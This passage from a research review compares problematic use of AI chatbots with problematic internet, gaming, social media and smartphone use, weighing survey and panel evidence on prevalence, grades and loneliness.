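Sun and colleagues go further and argue that problematic AI use resembles one subtype of gaming disorder, which Lee and colleagues described in 2017. These "emotionally vulnerable" gamers have high levels of anxiety and depression, often after a difficult childhood, and play to escape their feelings. Some evidence supports the comparison. People who felt an emotional connection with AI were more likely to be in the high-risk group, whereas trust in the AI's competence made no significant difference. People with higher scores also brooded more (r = 0.40) and were under more stress (r = 0.30).

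But Sun and colleagues did not measure anxiety, depression or childhood experiences, which define the subtype. The strongest correlation they found was with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) (r = 0.52), which reflect inattention and impulsiveness at least as much as sadness. In the Hangzhou high school that Li, Hu and colleagues surveyed, ADHD symptoms also correlated with both internet addiction (r = 0.62) and gaming disorder (r = 0.41), more strongly than depression or anxiety did. The ADHD finding is therefore good evidence that problematic AI use has something in common with other problematic internet use, but it does not support singling out the emotional subtype.

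How people used AI also doesn't clearly show whether the problem is mainly emotional. PUGenAIS-9 scores correlated at 0.27 with using AI for emotional support, and almost as strongly with using it for creative work (0.23), repetitive tasks (0.22) and professional tasks (0.19). If the problem were mainly emotional, one would expect a wider gap.

The network evidence is weaker still. Escape is at the edge of the network, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign that it draws people in without holding the other symptoms together, as in the emotional subtype. But escape would also be expected at the edge if it were unimportant. The subtype is a reasonable guess that no one has properly tested. To do so, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI, gaming, anxiety and depression, and check whether the problem AI users resembled the emotionally vulnerable gamers more than other gamers.

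### Several problems in the same person

Studies that measure several kinds of problem use in the same people give a better idea of how closely problematic AI use is related to problematic internet, social media and gaming use. Their results need to be compared with how strongly those three are related to each other.

Li, Hu and colleagues gave three samples of young people in China a general internet addiction scale and the nine-question gaming scale. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.57. Among 8,194 first-year university students, 206 were over both cut-offs, while about 29 would be expected if the two problems were unrelated. But nearly half of the students over the gaming cut-off were below the cut-off for internet addiction.

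Other studies give very different results. *Association between behavioral addiction and psychological disorders among medical students*, which covered Egypt, Sudan and Libya, reports a correlation of 0.31 between problematic internet use and gaming. In *Development and validation of screening tool for excessive and problematic use*, the correlation was 0.11, too weak to be significant in a sample of 112 people. General internet problems and social media problems were more strongly correlated, at 0.64 in the screening tool study and 0.75 in *Early detection of problematic internet use among university students*.

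Part of this overlap arises because someone who spends all evening on Instagram is also on the internet all evening, and will answer both sets of questions accordingly. Comparing two specific activities, such as social media use and gaming, is fairer. Sánchez-Fernández and Borda-Mas surveyed 763 students in Seville, of whom about 66 had a social media problem. Roughly four in five of these also had a general internet problem. Only about four students had both a social media problem and a gaming problem, compared with the one expected by chance.

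#### Where AI use fits in

Emotional dependence on AI and addiction to short videos were clearly different problems in a sample of 1,676 Chinese school pupils (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*). The correlation between the two scores was 0.22, which means they shared less than 5 percent of their variation. A statistical model that treated them as two separate problems also fit the pupils' answers much better than one that treated them as a single "digital dependence", scoring 0.92 against 0.47 on a common index where 1 is a perfect fit.

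It is less clear why they differed. Yang and colleagues adapted their five AI questions from a scale for emotional dependence on other people, such as romantic partners, and deliberately left out loss of control and functional impairment. A scale for emotional dependence and a scale for loss of control might separate just as cleanly if both concerned the same technology. The team notes that the result doesn't distinguish emotional dependence on AI from problematic internet use or smartphone dependence, because the study compared AI only with short videos.

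In a January 2026 manuscript, *Identifying Generative AI Use Profiles Among College Students Using Latent Profile Analysis*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a closer connection with phones. They surveyed 5,748 students at four universities in western China and sorted them into four groups by how often, how long and why they used AI, how well they understood it, and how dependent they were on it. The 15 percent in the "problematic-dependent" group used AI most, understood it least, were the most likely to use it to escape and scored highest for smartphone addiction. Across the whole sample, AI dependency and smartphone addiction were moderately correlated.

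The measured overlap between AI dependency and smartphone dependency may be too high, partly because the two scales have common origins. Shi and colleagues based their five AI dependency questions on research into internet addiction and smartphone dependency. Many students also use chatbots on their phones, so the same hour can raise both scores. For gaming, Isbulan and colleagues cite a positive correlation between scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and a scale for internet gaming disorder, but both scales follow the DSM-5 gaming criteria.

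So far, scores on AI scales with addiction questions correlate with phone and gaming problems, while scores on a scale with questions about emotional need correlate only weakly (0.22) with short-video addiction. That weak correlation doesn't make AI a special case, because some of the older problems overlap just as little. The most helpful studies would give the same people scales for cognitive over-reliance, emotional dependence and gaming, but this group includes none.

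#### Replacing other problems or adding to them

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people with high scores for problematic AI use also had the highest scores for problematic phone use. If people were giving up one for the other, those with high AI scores should tend to have low phone scores. Problematic AI use therefore seems to accompany older problems more often than it replaces them.

That comparison is between people, but replacement happens within one person over time. A student who spends five hours a day on her phone might move two of those hours to a chatbot on her laptop. Her total time would stay the same, but she may still be above average on both, and a survey would record her as having two problems where she used to have one. Researchers would have to measure her use before and after she took up the chatbot to see the change.

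### How common each problem is

| Problem | People surveyed | Share with the problem | Rule | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | First-year students, Chengdu | 7.3% | 50 or more out of 100 | Li, Hu and colleagues |
| Internet | High school students, Hangzhou | 18.8% | 50 or more out of 100 | Li, Hu and colleagues |
| Internet | University students, Seville | 16.3% | 28 or more out of 56 | Sánchez-Fernández and Borda-Mas |
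| Social media | University students, Seville | 8.7% | 18 or more out of 30 | Sánchez-Fernández and Borda-Mas |
| Gaming | First-year students, Chengdu | 4.8% | 22 or more out of 45 | Li, Hu and colleagues |
| Gaming | High school students, Hangzhou | 15.8% | 22 or more out of 45 | Li, Hu and colleagues |
| Gaming | University students, Seville | 1.4% | One of the two highest answers to four or more of nine questions | Sánchez-Fernández and Borda-Mas |
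| AI | Adults in China and the US | 5–10% | No cut-off; highest of four profiles | Sun and colleagues |
| AI | University students, western China | 15% | No cut-off; one of four profiles | Shi and colleagues |

The AI figures look ordinary beside those for internet, social media and gaming use, but the ranges are so wide that almost any figure would. For general internet problems, Sánchez-Fernández and Borda-Mas cite a pooled average of 7 percent, with single studies ranging from 0.5 to 40 percent. For social media, they cite a pooled average of 24 percent, with studies ranging from 0 to 82 percent. For gaming, they cite pooled averages of 2.5 and 4.7 percent. *Genre-Specific Gaming Addiction and Flourishing in Adolescents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 8.8 percent for adolescents, from 155 studies in 33 countries.

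Estimates for AI vary as well. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same Chinese adolescents twice, using questions adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, and classified 17 percent of them as dependent on AI in the first survey and 24 percent in the second.

Measured prevalence depends as much on who is sampled as on the cut-off. Li, Hu and colleagues used the same scale and rule for two groups and found internet addiction in 7.3 percent of the first-year university students and 45.9 percent of adolescents in psychiatric hospitals. The AI figures come mostly from students and from adults who join paid survey panels, so they are weak evidence about whole populations. Shi and colleagues also excluded anyone in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication, which probably removed some of the students with the most serious problems.

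Comparisons within one sample are safer because at least the people are the same. In both Chengdu and Seville, general internet problems were more common than gaming problems. None of the studies in the table applied comparable rules to AI use and gaming in the same people, so they can't show whether problem AI use or problem gaming is more common.

Differences between men and women depend on the type of use. In Seville, gaming problems were more common among men, while internet and social media problems were more common among women. Male students also had higher gaming scores in all three Chinese samples. For AI, there is no settled pattern. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Isbulan and colleagues found a difference between the sexes, and women were overrepresented in the problem group of Shi and colleagues. Dagnino and colleagues, however, report that men were at higher risk in a few studies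 that used addiction questions. The disagreement may come partly from the definitions, since men and women could differ in emotional dependence without differing in over-reliance.

Even a well-chosen cut-off can make a rare problem look common. Suppose 20 in 1,000 students have a real disorder, and a questionnaire correctly identifies 18 of them but also wrongly identifies 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 students. The measured prevalence would be 6.7 percent instead of the true 2 percent, and almost three quarters of the students identified would have no disorder. Researchers can estimate this error for gaming by interviewing some of the people who score above the cut-off, but for AI use they would first have to agree on what the interviewer should look for.

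## Surveys at one point in time: grades, loneliness and withdrawal

Researchers can use one questionnaire to score people for problematic use and ask about their grades and loneliness. There are so many of these surveys on internet, social media and gaming use that researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the findings of many studies and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. For AI there are only individual surveys, several of them with about 200 people.

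### Grades and the older media

The best evidence on grades concerns gaming. Chew (2026) and two colleagues searched four databases for studies that compared scores for problematic gaming with test results or grade point averages (GPA, the average of a student's course grades), excluding studies in which students only rated their own performance. The remaining 23 articles covered 16,067 people aged 8 to 31 in 14 countries and gave an average correlation of −0.17. A few of the results came from studies that followed students over time, but the 19 one-time surveys alone gave a similar figure, −0.18.

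All 25 correlations in the analysis were negative, from −0.02 to −0.44. They varied so much that, by Chew's calculation, a new study of this kind could find anything between −0.36 and 0.03. Neither region, age group nor the share of male students explained the differences. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished weakened the average correlation only slightly, to −0.15. Chew's team also asked the researchers behind 32 articles for figures the analysis needed. Only six supplied them, so the average leaves out 26 relevant articles.

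Kuş (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of technology related factors*, found a similar average for gaming, −0.134, from 16 studies that mostly used game addiction scales. (He labels his averages d, the usual symbol for a difference in standard deviations, but he calculated them from correlations, so they can be read as r.) This does not independently confirm Chew's average because, judging by their sizes and questionnaires, at least ten samples appear in both meta-analyses. Chew and Kuş sometimes report different results for the same study. For 411 students in Malaysia, for example, Chew lists a correlation of −0.44 and Kuş lists −0.18.

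The link is weaker for smartphones. Paterna, Alcaraz-Ibáñez and colleagues (2024), in *Problematic smartphone use and academic achievement*, combined 29 one-time surveys of 48,490 students in total and found an average correlation of −0.110. The correlation was stronger among elementary and middle school pupils than among older students.

The average for social media is similar to that for gaming but much less reliable. *The impact of social networking addiction on the academic achievement* (Salari, Zarei and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of −0.172 from 16 studies of 6,472 university students. Six of the 16 correlations are positive, and they range from −0.896 among 80 students in Pakistan to +0.649 among 400 people in Nigeria. Neither extreme is believable. A correlation of −0.896 would mean that social media addiction accounted for 80 percent of the variation in grades,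 leaving little for ability, teaching or effort. The simple average is about −0.05 without the Pakistani study and about −0.10 without either study. The median of all 16 correlations is −0.11. An estimate near −0.10 is therefore safer than −0.172.

There is less agreement about internet use in general. *A scoping review of internet addiction and academic performance* (Baghcheghi and Koohestani, 2026) describes the evidence on health sciences students as conflicting and fragmented. It also notes that these students increasingly rely on the internet to learn. Long hours online, or using AI, may therefore reflect studying rather than problematic use.

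### How much a correlation of −0.10 amounts to

Suppose problem use and exam marks correlate at r = −0.10, and the exam has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Students whose problem use is one standard deviation above the mean would then score 69 on average, which is 0.10 standard deviations below the mean mark. Problem use would explain 1 percent of the variation in marks.

If both scores follow bell curves, about 53 of every 100 students with above-average problem use would have below-average marks, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. With Chew's correlation of −0.17, the number rises to 55 and the expected loss for the student above rises to 1.7 marks. Correlations this weak can't be used to predict how a particular student will do.

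But a weak correlation does not rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose instead that the 5 percent of students with the highest scores for problem use lose ten marks each and nobody else loses any. The correlation across all students is again about −0.10. Readers of a meta-analysis that reports only the average r can't tell whether this has happened or marks fall slightly with every step up the scale. The difference matters to a school, which would help a small group in the first case but might change the rules for everyone in the second.

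### Time spent and problem use

The number of hours students spend on games hardly seems to affect their grades. If heavy use lowered grades mainly by taking time from study, hours should matter whether or not the student had lost control. Drummond and Sauer (2014), in *Video-Games Do Not Negatively Impact Adolescent Academic Performance*, reanalysed results from PISA, an international programme of school tests, for more than 192,000 students in 22 countries. Scores in science, mathematics and reading differed negligibly between students who played often and those who played rarely.

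That finding is only partly comparable with Chew's, because PISA tests what students can do on one day, whereas a GPA can also include homework that a keen gamer hands in late. Still, with so many students, even a small link between playing often and scoring badly should have been visible.

For social media, Kuş combined 18 studies with a total of 77,457 students. Most of the studies measured time or frequency of use. The average correlation with grades was 0.025, which is not significantly different from zero. One odd result raised the average: in a sample of 335 students, using YouTube for educational purposes had a correlation of 0.8 with grades. Without that result, the plain average of the correlations moves from about 0.02 to about −0.03, still very close to zero.

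Smartphones do not fit this pattern. Kuş's average correlation for them, −0.129, mixes studies of phone time with studies of addiction, but he lists the individual correlations, so the two can be separated. The unweighted average is about −0.19 for the 12 results on phone time and about −0.11 for the 12 from scales of addiction or problem use. The strongest result for phone time, −0.38, came from a sample of 84 students and measured phone use during class, which competes directly with learning.

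These averages are not weighted by study size, and the samples differ. All 12 results for phone time came from university students, while most of the results for addiction scales came from schools. Even so, the averages give reason not to assume that time on a phone is harmless as long as the user stays in control. When and where people use a device may matter more than how long they use it each day.

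### AI dependency, grades and academic confidence

There is very little comparable evidence on AI and grades. Vasiliu describes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, of whom 32.7 percent showed what the researchers considered addictive patterns of chatbot use. The students used AI an average of 18.3 times a day, and 65.8 percent reported failed attempts to use it less. Students with more severe addiction tended to have worse academic results, weaker critical thinking, less development in writing and less knowledge of the subject. The link with academic results runs in the same direction as for gaming, but Vasiliu doesn't report its strength, and one survey of this size can't show whether it is equally strong.

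Other researchers have asked about students' confidence instead of their grades. Asiri (2026), in *AI Dependency, Academic Self-Efficacy, and Depressive Symptoms Among Medical Students*, surveyed 207 students at three public universities in Riyadh. Students who were more dependent on AI had higher academic self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with academic demands such as mastering difficult material. Someone one standard deviation higher in dependency was about 0.30 standard deviations higher in self-efficacy, after Asiri adjusted for gender, age, year of study and daily hours of AI use.

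Hours of use had the opposite relation to confidence. Among students with the same level of dependency, those who used AI for more than four hours a day were less confident than those who used it for less than one. Dependency and time therefore need to be measured separately for AI too, though here longer use, rather than dependency, was associated with the worse outcome.

The link between dependency and confidence may come from the wording of the questions. On the self-efficacy scale, students rate whether they can meet the demands of university, but not whether they could do so without AI. A student who leaves the hardest part of each assignment to ChatGPT may expect to succeed because she expects to have ChatGPT. She could also truthfully agree on the dependency scale that she feels less confident when AI has not confirmed her work. Asiri recorded each student's GPA in one of three bands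 but left it out of the statistical model, so the analysis does not show whether the confident students had good grades.

Ayyildiz (2026), in *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students*, found what looks like the reverse in a survey of 650 undergraduates. Students who felt academically incompetent used AI more, as did those with impostor feelings (doubting their ability despite evidence of success). Students with greater academic wellbeing used it less. But Ayyildiz measured AI use, not dependence, so her result is closer to Asiri's finding about hours than it first appears. Students who feel incompetent also don't necessarily have low grades, since someone with impostor feelings may have excellent grades and still use AI often.

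Even a larger survey of AI dependency and GPA could miss the harm that most concerns teachers. If AI raises a student's coursework marks by five points and lowers her exam marks by five, and both count equally, her average stays the same. If this were typical of dependent students, the correlation between dependency and GPA would be near zero even though they had learned less.

### Loneliness

Loneliness is more strongly linked to problematic internet use than grades are. In *The association between internet-use-disorder symptoms and loneliness*, Mestre-Bach, Paiva, San Martín Iniguez and their colleagues combined studies that used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire with full scores from 20 to 80. People with symptoms of an internet-use disorder averaged 49.35, compared with 43.78 for people without them. The gap was similar for the particular types of internet-use disorder the team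 examined.

The pooled difference was 5.18, with a margin of error from 2.05 to 8.34. The team labels this figure as standardised, but a gap of 5.18 standard deviations would leave almost no overlap between the groups, and the figure is close to the difference in points. If the standard deviation is about 10 points, the gap is half a standard deviation, and the average person with symptoms would be lonelier than about 70 percent of those without. For two groups of equal size, a gap that large corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, similar to the 0.24 that Kardefelt-Winther found between loneliness and gaming-related harm among World of Warcraft players.

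#### Older adults in Guangzhou

The most informative AI survey on loneliness covers people much older than the typical gamer. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. In the previous three months, 168 of them had talked with AI for company or reassurance, or to share feelings and everyday experiences. Most used Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The other 259 had not used AI, or had used it only for practical tasks such as finding information.

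The users were less lonely, averaging 5.01 on a short version of the UCLA loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9, compared with 5.87 for the non-users. This gap of about half a standard deviation grew to about 1.2 points when Chen and colleagues adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement, human contact and other circumstances. Users were 1.6 points less lonely than non-users among people with relatively few human contacts, but only 0.7 points less lonely among people with relatively many.

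The comparisons differ, which may be why this appears to contradict the internet findings. Mestre-Bach and colleagues compared people with and without symptoms of a disorder, whereas most of the AI users in Guangzhou may have had no problem. It would be fairer to compare AI users who depend on it heavily with those who do not.

Chen and colleagues measured emotional dependence by asking people to rate four statements from 1 to 5. The statements were about relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when the application was unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and finding emotions hard to manage without those conversations. Each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even among people with similar frequency of use and human contact. People one standard deviation higher in dependence were about 0.43 standard deviations lonelier.

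Frequency of use had no clear relation to loneliness. In the same analysis, each step up in frequency went with 0.22 points less loneliness, but the margin of error ran from 0.52 points less to 0.08 points more. This doesn't show that frequency is irrelevant, because the questionnaire offered users only three choices: less than weekly, one to four days a week, and at least five days a week. Someone who chats for five minutes a day would be in the same category as someone who chats for five hours a day.

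Within these limits, the result resembles the pattern for games and social media, where problem use was linked to worse outcomes but the amount of use hardly was. It also supports distinguishing emotional dependence from ordinary companionship. A widower who enjoys telling a chatbot about his day is in a different position from one who can't calm down without it, even if both use it every day.

The sample can't show how common either situation is. The researchers recruited people who came to six community health centres or related activities, and the users were better educated and more confident with smartphone applications than the non-users. About a quarter of the users had someone help them operate the application. Among the 124 who used it without help, each additional point of dependence was still associated with 0.62 more points of loneliness.

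#### Loneliness in learning

Ayyildiz studied a narrower kind of loneliness, asking health professions students about feeling cut off in class, in clinical practice, and when working with others or seeking help. Those who felt more cut off used AI more. She suggests that students who are afraid of looking incompetent may prefer a chatbot because it is always available and does not expose them to their classmates' judgement. Such use would be a form of compensation and would not require a loss of control.

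She also describes how continuing to take questions to AI could leave the student with fewer discussions with classmates and make her feel even more cut off. A general loneliness scale could miss this, since the student may have plenty of friends outside her course.

### Social withdrawal

A survey at one point in time can't measure social withdrawal directly, because it can't show whether contact has dropped. At best, it can show that heavy users have less contact than others. Many researchers measure something else. For example, *The Correlation Between Internet Addiction and Interpersonal Relationship*, a meta-analysis of studies of teenagers and college students, covers trouble in relationships, which a student can have even with friends she sees every day.

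The Guangzhou survey measured social contact with six questions about how many relatives and friends people were in touch with, could talk to about private matters and could ask for help. AI did not count as a contact. On a scale from 0 to 30, users of AI companionship averaged 14.36 and non-users 16.57. A third of the users scored below 12, which the researchers treated as a limited network, compared with 17 percent of the non-users. More dependent users tended to have smaller networks, with a correlation of −0.30.

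The users therefore had fewer people in their lives but felt less lonely. A fall in loneliness alone would not prove that chatbots are good for someone's social life, because a person could feel better while losing touch with friends, and a loneliness scale would measure only the improvement.

It is unclear whether AI use caused any of the users to lose touch with people. Many older people have small social networks because relatives have died or moved away, or because they can no longer get about easily, and some may have turned to a chatbot afterwards.

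### The figures side by side

Figures that are not correlations (r) are labelled, because they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Technology and measure | Outcome | Result | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic gaming | Grades or test scores | r = −0.17 | 23 articles, 16,067 people | Chew |
| Gaming, mostly addiction scales | Academic performance | r = −0.134 | 16 studies, 8,767 people | Kuş |
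| Gaming frequency | Test scores | Negligible differences | Over 192,000 students | Drummond and Sauer |
| Social media addiction | Academic performance | r = −0.172 | 16 studies, 6,472 people | Salari and colleagues |
| Social media, mostly time or frequency | Academic performance | r = 0.025, not significant | 18 studies, 77,457 people | Kuş |
| Problematic smartphone use | Academic achievement | r = −0.110 | 29 studies, 48,490 people | Paterna and colleagues |
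| Smartphones, time and addiction mixed | Academic performance | r = −0.129 | 29 results, 37,942 people | Kuş |
| AI addiction | Academic results | Negative link | One survey, 248 people | Vasiliu |
| AI dependency | Academic self-efficacy | 0.30 standard deviations higher per standard deviation | One survey, 207 people | Asiri |
| Symptoms of internet-use disorder | Loneliness | About 5 points higher on the UCLA scale | Meta-analysis | Mestre-Bach and colleagues |
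| AI companionship, users against non-users | Loneliness | About 1.2 points lower on a scale from 3 to 9 | One survey, 427 people | Chen and colleagues |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Loneliness | 0.75 points higher per point of dependence | 168 users in that survey | Chen and colleagues |
| Frequency of AI companionship | Loneliness | No clear link | The same 168 users | Chen and colleagues |

The evidence that excessive AI use parallels problematic internet, social media and gaming use is stronger for loneliness than for grades, but it depends heavily on one sample of older adults. Problematic use of the older media has a small but fairly consistent link with lower grades. For AI, one small survey points in the same direction, and findings about confidence are mixed.

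### Why these correlations do not show causes

#### Which came first

Low grades can lead to heavy gaming as well as result from it. Chew suggests that students who do badly may play to escape their disappointment or to satisfy a need for achievement by winning something rare in a game.

Students use AI to improve their work, but they rarely play video games for that purpose. A correlation of −0.10 between use and marks is therefore even harder to interpret for AI than for gaming. Suppose a student who uses AI more than her classmates would get 55 on an essay without help and gets 60 with ChatGPT, while the class average is 70. Her mark is below average even though AI raised it. If many weak students use AI this way, AI use will correlate negatively with marks despite raising theirs.

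It is equally unclear whether loneliness or dependence came first in Guangzhou, and Chen and colleagues consider it plausible that each increases the other.

#### Shared causes

Depression could lead to both heavy use and low marks, because it can make studying harder and a distraction more attractive. *The Association Between Internet Addiction and Adolescents’ Mental Health*, a meta-analysis, gives a correlation of 0.318 between internet addiction and depression. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, Chavez Sosa and Huancahuire-Vega (2026) found almost the same correlation, 0.316, for dependent AI use among 187 medical students in Peru. They excluded students who reported a diagnosed mental disorder or were taking psychiatric medication, so the link is not confined to people with a known illness.

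A shared cause could easily produce correlations as small as those with grades. If depression were the only thing connecting problem use with marks, the correlation between them would be:

r(use, marks) = r(use, depression) × r(depression, marks)

Suppose that depression correlates with marks at −0.30 and that use has no effect on marks. Multiplying −0.30 by 0.32 still gives a correlation of about −0.10 between use and marks, which is close to the figure for smartphones. Symptoms of ADHD correlated at 0.52 with problematic AI use in the study by Sun and colleagues, so an even weaker correlation with marks, −0.20, would be enough to produce a similar figure.

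Researchers can adjust for depression or ADHD if they have measured it, but the adjustment is incomplete if the measure is imprecise. Asiri, for example, measured depressive symptoms with two questions. Two students who gave the same answers could differ greatly in how depressed they were, and the adjustment would not account for that difference. The meta-analyses of grades mostly combine simple correlations that are not adjusted for mental health.

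#### Grades that students report themselves

Students may not report their grades accurately. If weaker students round theirs up, their grades will look more like everyone else's, and the correlation will probably be too small. It could also be too large, for example if students in a gloomy mood exaggerate both how bad their grades are and how much trouble they have with technology.

Paterna and colleagues found no clear difference between results based on grade point averages, test scores and self-reported grades. This is mildly reassuring, but only three of their 33 results used self-reported grades. Researchers could settle this by asking students for permission to use university records, which would also let them separate exams from coursework.

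#### Questions that overlap

Answers to two questionnaires can also correlate because the questions resemble each other. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* surveyed 1,872 students using a scale for problematic AI use that includes a question about academic avoidance. Students who put off coursework therefore get higher scores for problematic AI use. If a researcher compared these scores with academic performance, both measures would partly reflect the same avoidance. The research team tried to limit this overlap by leaving academic engagement out of the analysis that sorted students into risk groups, but academic avoidance was still one of the six measures that defined those groups.

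The Peruvian study has a similar weakness. Its five-question AI dependence scale covers worry about performance, a feeling of vulnerability and the fear of becoming obsolete. Anxious people are likely to agree with such statements however much they rely on AI, so the wording may account for part of the 0.336 correlation between dependence and anxiety.

Research on smartphones suggests that the strength of the correlation with problem use can depend greatly on which outcome is measured. *The relationship between academic burnout and problematic smartphone use* (Wang, Madon and colleagues, 2026) combined 79 studies with 68,162 participants and found a correlation of 0.438 between problem use and burnout, a state of exhaustion with one's studies. That is about four times as strong as the correlation with achievement. Burnout may be more closely connected with problem use than grades are. But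 people report both burnout and problem use themselves, and someone in low spirits may report more of both.

Gaming scales have the same problem, since one of the nine DSM-5 criteria covers damage to education. A question about hours of play doesn't overlap with grades in this way, which could partly explain why problem gaming correlates with grades when gaming frequency does not. One question in nine is unlikely to produce the whole correlation, and researchers could check by recalculating it without that question.

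## Studies that follow the same people over months or years

Researchers use panel studies to help find out whether loneliness or heavy use comes first. In these studies, they ask the same people the same questions two or more times, and they call each round a wave.

### How the cross-lagged model works

Researchers often analyse panels with a cross-lagged model. For loneliness and problem use it has two equations, with every score expressed in standard deviations from the average:

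later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + e₁

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + e₂

a and c measure how strongly people's earlier scores predict their later scores on the same questionnaire, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything the equations leave out. Researchers are mainly interested in b and d, the cross-lagged coefficients. Suppose two students are equally lonely in September, but one scores one standard deviation higher on problem gaming. If b is 0.10, she should be 0.10 standard deviations lonelier than the other student in March.

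The displacement hypothesis predicts a positive b, while the compensation hypothesis, in which loneliness comes first, predicts a positive d. Both can be positive, in which case loneliness and problem use may each increase the other.

Adjusting for earlier scores makes a large difference. Suppose loneliness in September correlates at 0.28 with problem gaming in March. Suppose also that loneliness and gaming already correlated at 0.30 in September, and that September and March gaming scores correlate at 0.60. Lonely students who gamed more in September and simply carried on would produce a correlation of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 by themselves. The coefficient depends on what is left over:

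d = (0.28 − 0.30 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.11

Even after this adjustment, researchers can mistake a lasting difference between people for an effect of use. For example, a heavy gamer may have been lonely for years, while an occasional gamer rarely feels lonely. If the heavy gamer has an unusually good week in September and the occasional gamer an unusually bad one, they may get the same loneliness score. When both are back to normal in March, the heavy gamer is lonelier. The model counts this gap towards the effect of gaming, although neither person's usual level of loneliness has changed.

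Newer versions, such as the random-intercept cross-lagged model, deal with this by splitting each score in two:

score at one wave = the person's own average + the departure from it at that wave

Researchers then apply the two equations to the departures alone, to test whether someone who games more than she usually does is lonelier than she usually is a few months later. They need at least three waves of data. Even then, an unmeasured temporary cause, such as a breakup, can make gaming look responsible for later loneliness.

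### HomeNet

Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran the best-known early panel study, HomeNet. According to *In defense of the internet*, they recruited 93 families without internet access at home, gave each a computer, a connection and email accounts, and tracked their online activity for two years. This meant the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of how long they had been online.

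*Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles and became more depressed and lonely. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people used the internet heavily to communicate, and communicating usually does people good. The changes were small. The average local social circle, for example, shrank from about 24 people to 23.

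Internet use predicted later loneliness and depression, but people who were lonelier or more depressed at the start did not go on to use the internet more, according to a 1998 newspaper report, *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*. This counts against the idea that people use the internet to compensate for loneliness or depression, at least for families who had just received a free computer.

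HomeNet did not demonstrate a causal effect, although *In defense of the internet* treats it as the one study of its time that did. Every family got the internet, so Kraut's team could only compare heavier users with lighter ones, and people chose how much time to spend online. A teenager who was losing touch with friends for some other reason might have gone online more as a result.

In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut's team followed up 208 of the original participants after three years and found that the negative effects had mostly faded. Stress, however, increased. Carnegie Mellon News (2001) reports that the researchers were not sure why, but suggested that people might have more electronic messages to deal with.

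The team also surveyed 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998 or 1999. In this group, internet use was generally associated with better communication, more social involvement and greater wellbeing. Kraut's team described a "rich get richer" pattern, in which more use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, but worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support.

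One explanation for the change is that the internet became more useful for keeping in touch. A person who went online in 1995 knew few others with an email address, but by 1999 many of her friends and relatives would have had one. Chatbots may not improve in the same way, because she is no better connected to her friends if they all start using ChatGPT.

### Loneliness and the older media

HomeNet measured how much people used the internet, not whether they had lost control of it. The most useful summary for problem use is a meta-analysis by Fam and Männikkö (2025), in *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*, which combined 26 panel studies with 24,798 people. On average, earlier loneliness had a correlation of 0.28 with later problem use, and earlier problem use had a correlation of 0.29 with later loneliness. When Fam and Männikkö used the formula above to adjust for people's starting levels,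 the averages fell to 0.10 and 0.09. In one study of Chinese middle school students, the unadjusted correlation was 0.22, but the adjusted figure (the cross-lagged coefficient) was 0.05 and not significant.

A coefficient of 0.09 is small. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of ten points, someone one standard deviation above average in problem use would later score about one point higher than someone with average use who started out equally lonely. Under one guideline for cross-lagged coefficients, 0.07 to 0.12 still counts as medium, because current loneliness already predicts much of a person's loneliness six months later, which leaves less for other factors to explain.

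Studies with longer gaps between waves did not find a stronger link from problem use to later loneliness. The average coefficient was 0.14 for gaps of up to three months, 0.09 for gaps of three to six months and 0.07 for longer ones, and these differences could be due to chance. If the harm built up steadily, the coefficients should be larger for longer gaps.

The results for the four technologies are also similar. Problematic internet use predicted later loneliness at 0.12, gaming at 0.10, and social media and smartphone use at 0.08 each. In the other direction, loneliness predicted later problematic smartphone use somewhat more strongly (0.13) than problematic use of the other three (0.08 or 0.09). The gaming and social media figures are each based on only three to five results.

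The true effects may be smaller than these averages. A few studies that found no significant link did not report its size, so Fam and Männikkö could not include them. The formula also uses only two waves at a time, so it can't remove lasting differences between people. Someone who has been lonely and used her phone excessively since she was twelve could contribute to both averages even if neither problem made the other worse.

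Most of the individual panel studies in the meta-analysis point in the same direction as its overall result. For example, *The relationship between loneliness and problematic social media usage* (Wu, Feng and Zhang, 2024) followed 538 Chinese students for a year and found that loneliness and problematic social media use each predicted the other.

*The bidirectional association between peer relationships and internet addiction* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 articles on 45,212 people and found the same pattern for friendships as for loneliness. People with worse peer relationships were more likely to develop internet addiction later, and those with more internet addiction tended to have worse peer relationships later. The strength of both links varied with people's cultural background. Peer relationships are closer to social withdrawal than loneliness scores are, though people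 can have trouble with friends without having less contact with them.

### Chatbots for company: a year with 2,149 adults

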